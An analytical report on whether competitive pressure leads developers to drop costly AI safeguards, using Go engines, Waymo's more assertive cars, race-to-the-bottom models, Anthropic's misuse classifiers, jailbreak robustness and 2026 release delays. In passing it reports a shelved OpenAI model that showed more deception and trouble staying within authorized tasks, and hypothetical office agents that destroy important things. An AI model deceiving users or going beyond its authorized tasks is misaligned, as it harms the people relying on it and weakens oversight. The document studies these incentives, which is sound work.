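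Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each person don't solve the problem. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap for the robot even if it knows everyone's current course. People get through because others make room for them, so the planner has to predict how the crowd will respond to the robot. Their method models the robot and the pedestrians together. It assumes that pedestrians will cooperate, which is reasonable on a pavement but would be disastrous against a Go opponent.

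People can also take advantage of a car that waits for certainty. In 2015 the *New York Times* reported that one of Google's early self-driving cars had got stuck at a four-way stop in 2009 because it was waiting for the other cars to stop completely and their drivers kept inching forward. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A rule meant to prevent accidents kept the cars from moving until someone removed the cone.

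*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models crossing the road as a game of chicken. Pedestrians who know that a car will always yield can step out whenever they like, so in theory driverless cars could become very slow in busy areas. The incidents show that people can exploit a cautious car, but not how often this happens or how much time the cars lose.

### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

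The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. He did not mention people exploiting the cars, so his account is weak evidence that exploitation drove the change.

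Passengers noticed the difference. Human Progress' *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, an extract from the same article, describes a woman who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown. One had kept her waiting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now takes them there without hesitation. A pedestrian was unpleasantly surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front end on a crosswalk. The host in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) also mentioned abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns when introducing an interview with the *Journal*'s reporter.

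In all three systems, developers cut back on caution when it visibly hurt performance, and added safeguards after equally visible failures. Stockfish's developers can measure a loss of 2 Elo, and Waymo's passengers complain when a car won't move. KataGo's developer added training positions after the ring attack. But the default settings only show which safeguards developers kept out of those someone tried. KataGo has no penalty on uncertain positions, and there is no sign that anyone tested one and rejected it.

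A mistake can also do more harm on the road than in chess. If Stockfish misjudges a fortress, a user gets a wrong evaluation or loses half a point. A self-driving taxi that misjudges a gap can injure someone who never chose to use it, while the passengers and the company benefit from the faster trip. Waymo also answers to regulators who can investigate it and require recalls. But stopping in traffic is dangerous too, so a more assertive car isn't necessarily less safe.

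### The safety record

eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports Waymo's published figures of 91 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and a 96 percent lower rate of injury-causing crashes at intersections. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* cites a reinsurer's finding of 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when compared with newer cars that have driver-assistance systems.

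None of these figures isolates the effect of the change in driving style. The insurance study dates from 2024, before the *Journal*'s report, and the crash figures combine several years of driving. They show that Waymo's cars were much safer than human drivers overall, but the average could still hide an increase in risk after the change.

Regulators opened investigations into crashes and traffic violations, and Waymo recalled software after minor collisions, including one with a telephone pole in Phoenix. In December 2025, Waymo announced another recall because its cars had passed stopped school buses. These cases may be unrelated to assertiveness. The pole collision, for example, was a problem of perception or planning at low speed.

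A proper comparison would use crash rates per mile on the same streets before and after the update. For serious crashes, that would take a long time. If the cars had two per 100 million miles before the update and the new style doubled that rate, Waymo would need nearly 600 million miles in each period to distinguish the increase clearly from chance. Hard braking, near misses and minor collisions are far more common, so a change would show up in them sooner, though a rise in near misses need not mean an equal rise in serious injuries.

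## Whether competition keeps costly safeguards out of AI products

A developer may leave out a safeguard if buyers can see that it lowers performance but can't see the harm it prevents. Suppose two companies sell AI agents that do office work. The ordinary agent finishes 90 percent of its tasks and destroys something important in 1 percent. The cautious one finishes 86 percent and destroys something important in 0.1 percent. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks that counts only finished tasks will usually show the 4-point gap, but a buyer who tries the ordinary agent on 20 tasks has an 82 percent chance of seeing no damage. If buyers choose on that evidence, the company without the safeguard gains customers, and its rival has to drop the safeguard too or lose business. Stockfish's testing rule has a similar effect because it measures rating gains and hardly registers rare failures.

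However, a business that gives the ordinary agent 100,000 tasks can expect about 1,000 destructive errors and will notice them. The argument that competition keeps safeguards out is strongest for failures that are too rare for a single customer to see, or that harm someone else.

### A model of a race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, present a simple model of this pressure. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, not ordinary product sales. The model has five parts:

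1. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 after a disaster. The "enmity" e runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

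Full safety precautions lower a team's score by one point, so µ is the spread of capabilities measured in units of that loss. When µ is large, the loss is small compared with the differences in capability between teams.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

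s = µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, no team gains by cutting safety, and all of them choose s = 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

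| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more hostility between them and, to the researchers' surprise, more information about capabilities. But extra teams can reduce the danger when precautions slow teams down only slightly and each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams, which take more risks, are then less likely to win.

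The teams would all be better off if they could agree to be careful. With five teams, e = 1 and public capabilities, each has an expected payoff of about 0.07, compared with 0.20 if all five chose total safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study one remedy, a promise by developers to share extreme profits. In the model, sharing lowers e because it makes losing less bad.

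The amount of performance lost to precautions also has a large effect. With five teams, e = 1 and public capabilities, raising µ from 2 to 20 cuts the probability of disaster from 67 percent to 12 percent. If competing Go programs were spread over 200 Elo, a safeguard that weakened a program by about 110 Elo, as retraining weakened v9, would correspond to a µ of nearly 2, and one that weakened it by 10 Elo would correspond to a µ of 20.

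The model leaves out several features of a product market. It has one winner and one decision, whereas software companies share a market and can restore a safeguard in the next release. In the model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, including the one that caused it. A company whose product harms outsiders may escape most of the damage, which gives it less reason to be careful than a team in the model. Because safety always lowers the score, the model also cannot represent customers who pay extra for reliability.

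### Later models and an experiment

In a later model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Spending on safety makes a disaster less likely, while spending on performance improves a developer's position against its rivals. If the developers are alike, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only when performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A tax on computing could therefore backfire. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster very unlikely.

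*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews two other recent models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever only if the risk is low, and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace.

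That last result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that ignorance is safest, probably because the teams in their model choose only once. When firms choose repeatedly, each has to see that the other is still holding back, and secrecy makes that harder. Evaluators who publish how fast a company is advancing could therefore increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model but reduce it when firms choose repeatedly.

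*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. In each round, a participant could move forward one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Choosing the unsafe option more often raised a participant's risk of a setback. Participants' choices depended mainly on earlier moves and on whether they were behind, and much less on the maximum risk or their general willingness to gamble. This suggests that a developer's position in the race may matter more than its attitude to risk. But the setback affected only the participant, so the experiment is weak evidence about risks that developers impose on everyone else.

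### When a developer would keep the safeguard

A profit-seeking developer keeps a safeguard if

profit lost through weaker performance < chance of the failure it prevents × loss to the developer if it happens

Suppose a safeguard reduces profit by £2 million and removes a 1 percent chance of a failure that would do £1 billion of harm. The expected harm is £10 million, so the safeguard is well worth having. But a developer that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm leaves the safeguard out, because doing so saves it £1 million on average. It would keep the safeguard if it expected to bear more than a fifth.

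Liability makes the developer bear more of the harm. Customers who demand reliability do the same by buying less, provided they find out about the failures. A regulation that binds every seller keeps a careful developer from losing most of the sales it would otherwise lose to rivals, though it doesn't prevent losses to companies the rule doesn't cover. Developers are also more likely to keep cheaper safeguards. If this one reduced profit by only £500,000, even the developer that bears a tenth of the harm would keep it.

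Liability is probably too weak on its own for the largest risks, because the damages could exceed what a company can pay. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but says it does not align incentives on its own.

Competition for staff may reward safeguards too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. Amodei is defending the strategy of his own company, Anthropic,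 and gives no examples that an outsider could check. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want.

### What safeguards against misuse have cost

Anthropic has published the cost of two versions of one safeguard, its classifiers. These are separate models that check conversations and block dangerous ones, such as requests for help with chemical weapons. Anthropic has kept them, although they mainly protect people who are not its customers and competition might therefore be expected to remove them.

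*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the January 2025 version of its classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is about 19 conversations, so sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. A Go program with the same overhead would lose about 46 Elo, based on the earlier estimate of 150 Elo per doubling of search.

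In the next version, a very small classifier that takes little computation monitors every exchange, and a larger classifier serves as a second stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this system refuses 0.05 percent of production queries, or one in 2,000. Testers found no universal jailbreak (a single trick for getting round the safeguards) that could extract answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

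The paper reports 3.5 percent added computation relative to the previous generation of classifiers, whereas the 23.7 percent was relative to the model itself. The refusal figures are not quite comparable either, because one is an increase across conversations and the other is a rate per query. Still, both the added computation and the refusals seem to have fallen considerably.

Anthropic put classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, eight months before publishing the more efficient second version, although the deployed classifiers may already have improved on the January 2025 figures. So at least one developer adopted the safeguard while its overhead was still high and reduced the overhead afterwards. The two papers do not show whether other developers adopted similar classifiers once the overhead fell.

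Buyers may also have found extra computation easier to accept than a loss of quality, since it makes a model slower or more expensive to run but doesn't lower its benchmark scores. And a system that wrongly refuses one query in 2,000 will rarely annoy an ordinary user.

Another possible safeguard is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning made the models harder to manipulate across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. The models had no special training against these attacks. Customers already pay for longer reasoning because it improves answers, so a developer can sell this protection as part of a better product. Extra search similarly makes a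 Go program both stronger and somewhat harder to exploit.

Extra computation at inference time has limits similar to those of extra search in Go. Zaremba and colleagues found important exceptions to the rule that it makes models more robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that it helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so it may not replace adversarial training. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that it makes models less robust if the attacker can see the intermediate reasoning, so a company that shows users the full reasoning may lose the protection.

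### Releases and training runs that developers delayed

In 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic made safety decisions that slowed them down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* appeared in August, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had not said when its largest reinforcement learning run would resume.

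In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had shown more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

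OpenAI clearly lost some time by holding the model back, but that decision is weak evidence against the argument that competition keeps costly safeguards out of AI products. Customers would notice a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too.

Anthropic's decision concerned risks that customers are less likely to see. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned settings a thief would need to copy it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

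*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

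Both figures can be right, because the next model may arrive six weeks later while Anthropic's other research continues, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks another measure could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this up while AI was taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. A developer that accepts losing a few days or weeks might still refuse to lose several months.

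A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the pause was real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised a related concern about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

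ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, so investors did not seem to mind the delay. But one day's trading is very weak evidence of what investors think safety costs, because the company had been public for less than two weeks and, as Nolan notes, rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

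### Clauses, testimony and a lawsuit

In the 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling severe risks, OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

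The clause still appears to be in force, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) refers readers to the same version of the framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in 2025. Such clauses show that developers want the option to weaken their safeguards if a rival releases a model without them, but they don't show that any developer has used that option. They also reduce the incentive to be careful, because one careless release could give several other companies a reason to relax their rules.

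*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, also says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down on its own. It asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow the whole field. However, the statement does not name any safeguard that competition removed.

A commenter on the post about Anthropic's delay explains why even a worried developer might keep going. Suppose a company puts the chance that things go well at 80 percent if it builds advanced AI quickly and 60 percent if a rival does. If it expects the rival to continue, stopping alone looks like a mistake. But every company can reason this way if each believes it is the most careful, and at least some of them must be wrong.

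A binding agreement would solve the problem in the race models, but companies that try to make one themselves may face legal trouble. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. The allegation is unproven, but the risk of a long case could discourage companies from coordinating even if they would win.

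Companies can avoid much of that risk by asking for public rules instead. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would require outside testing and limit how quickly developers can use new models to build better ones. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes shared safety standards. Both proposals fit the idea that a developer minds a safeguard less when its rivals have to adopt it too. They also fit a less flattering explanation, that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller competitors.

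### Cautious search in language-model agents

None of these measures makes a model search more cautiously. Classifiers block dangerous conversations, longer reasoning gives a model more time without making it favor options with less uncertainty, and a delay changes only the release date. So Anthropic's willingness to pay for classifiers does not show that a developer would accept an agent that finishes fewer tasks.

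Neither Anthropic's classifier papers nor the two companies' announcements describe a deployed language-model agent that searches over actions and gives lower scores to the ones it is uncertain about. Such an agent may exist, since companies publish little about how their products choose actions. Without a documented case of a developer testing this kind of search and then dropping it, there is no direct evidence that competition has kept it out of products. Developers may never have tried it, or may lack an uncertainty estimate good enough to make it useful.

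The commercial prospects of risk-averse search probably depend on where the agent applies it. In the planning tests by Rigter and colleagues, it lowered average returns by more than a fifth. If an office agent's completion rate fell from 90 to 70 percent, most buyers would leave. A developer could instead use risk-averse search only before actions the agent cannot undo, such as deleting files or sending money. Completion rates would then fall much less, and the search would prevent failures that customers notice and complain about.

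A developer could measure the penalty's effects by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it, then publishing the completion rate and the rate of destructive errors for each version. At the error rates in the opening example, 1 percent and 0.1 percent, about 2,000 tasks per version would be plenty to show the difference. Buyers could then see how many destructive errors the penalty prevents as well as how much it lowers the completion rate.
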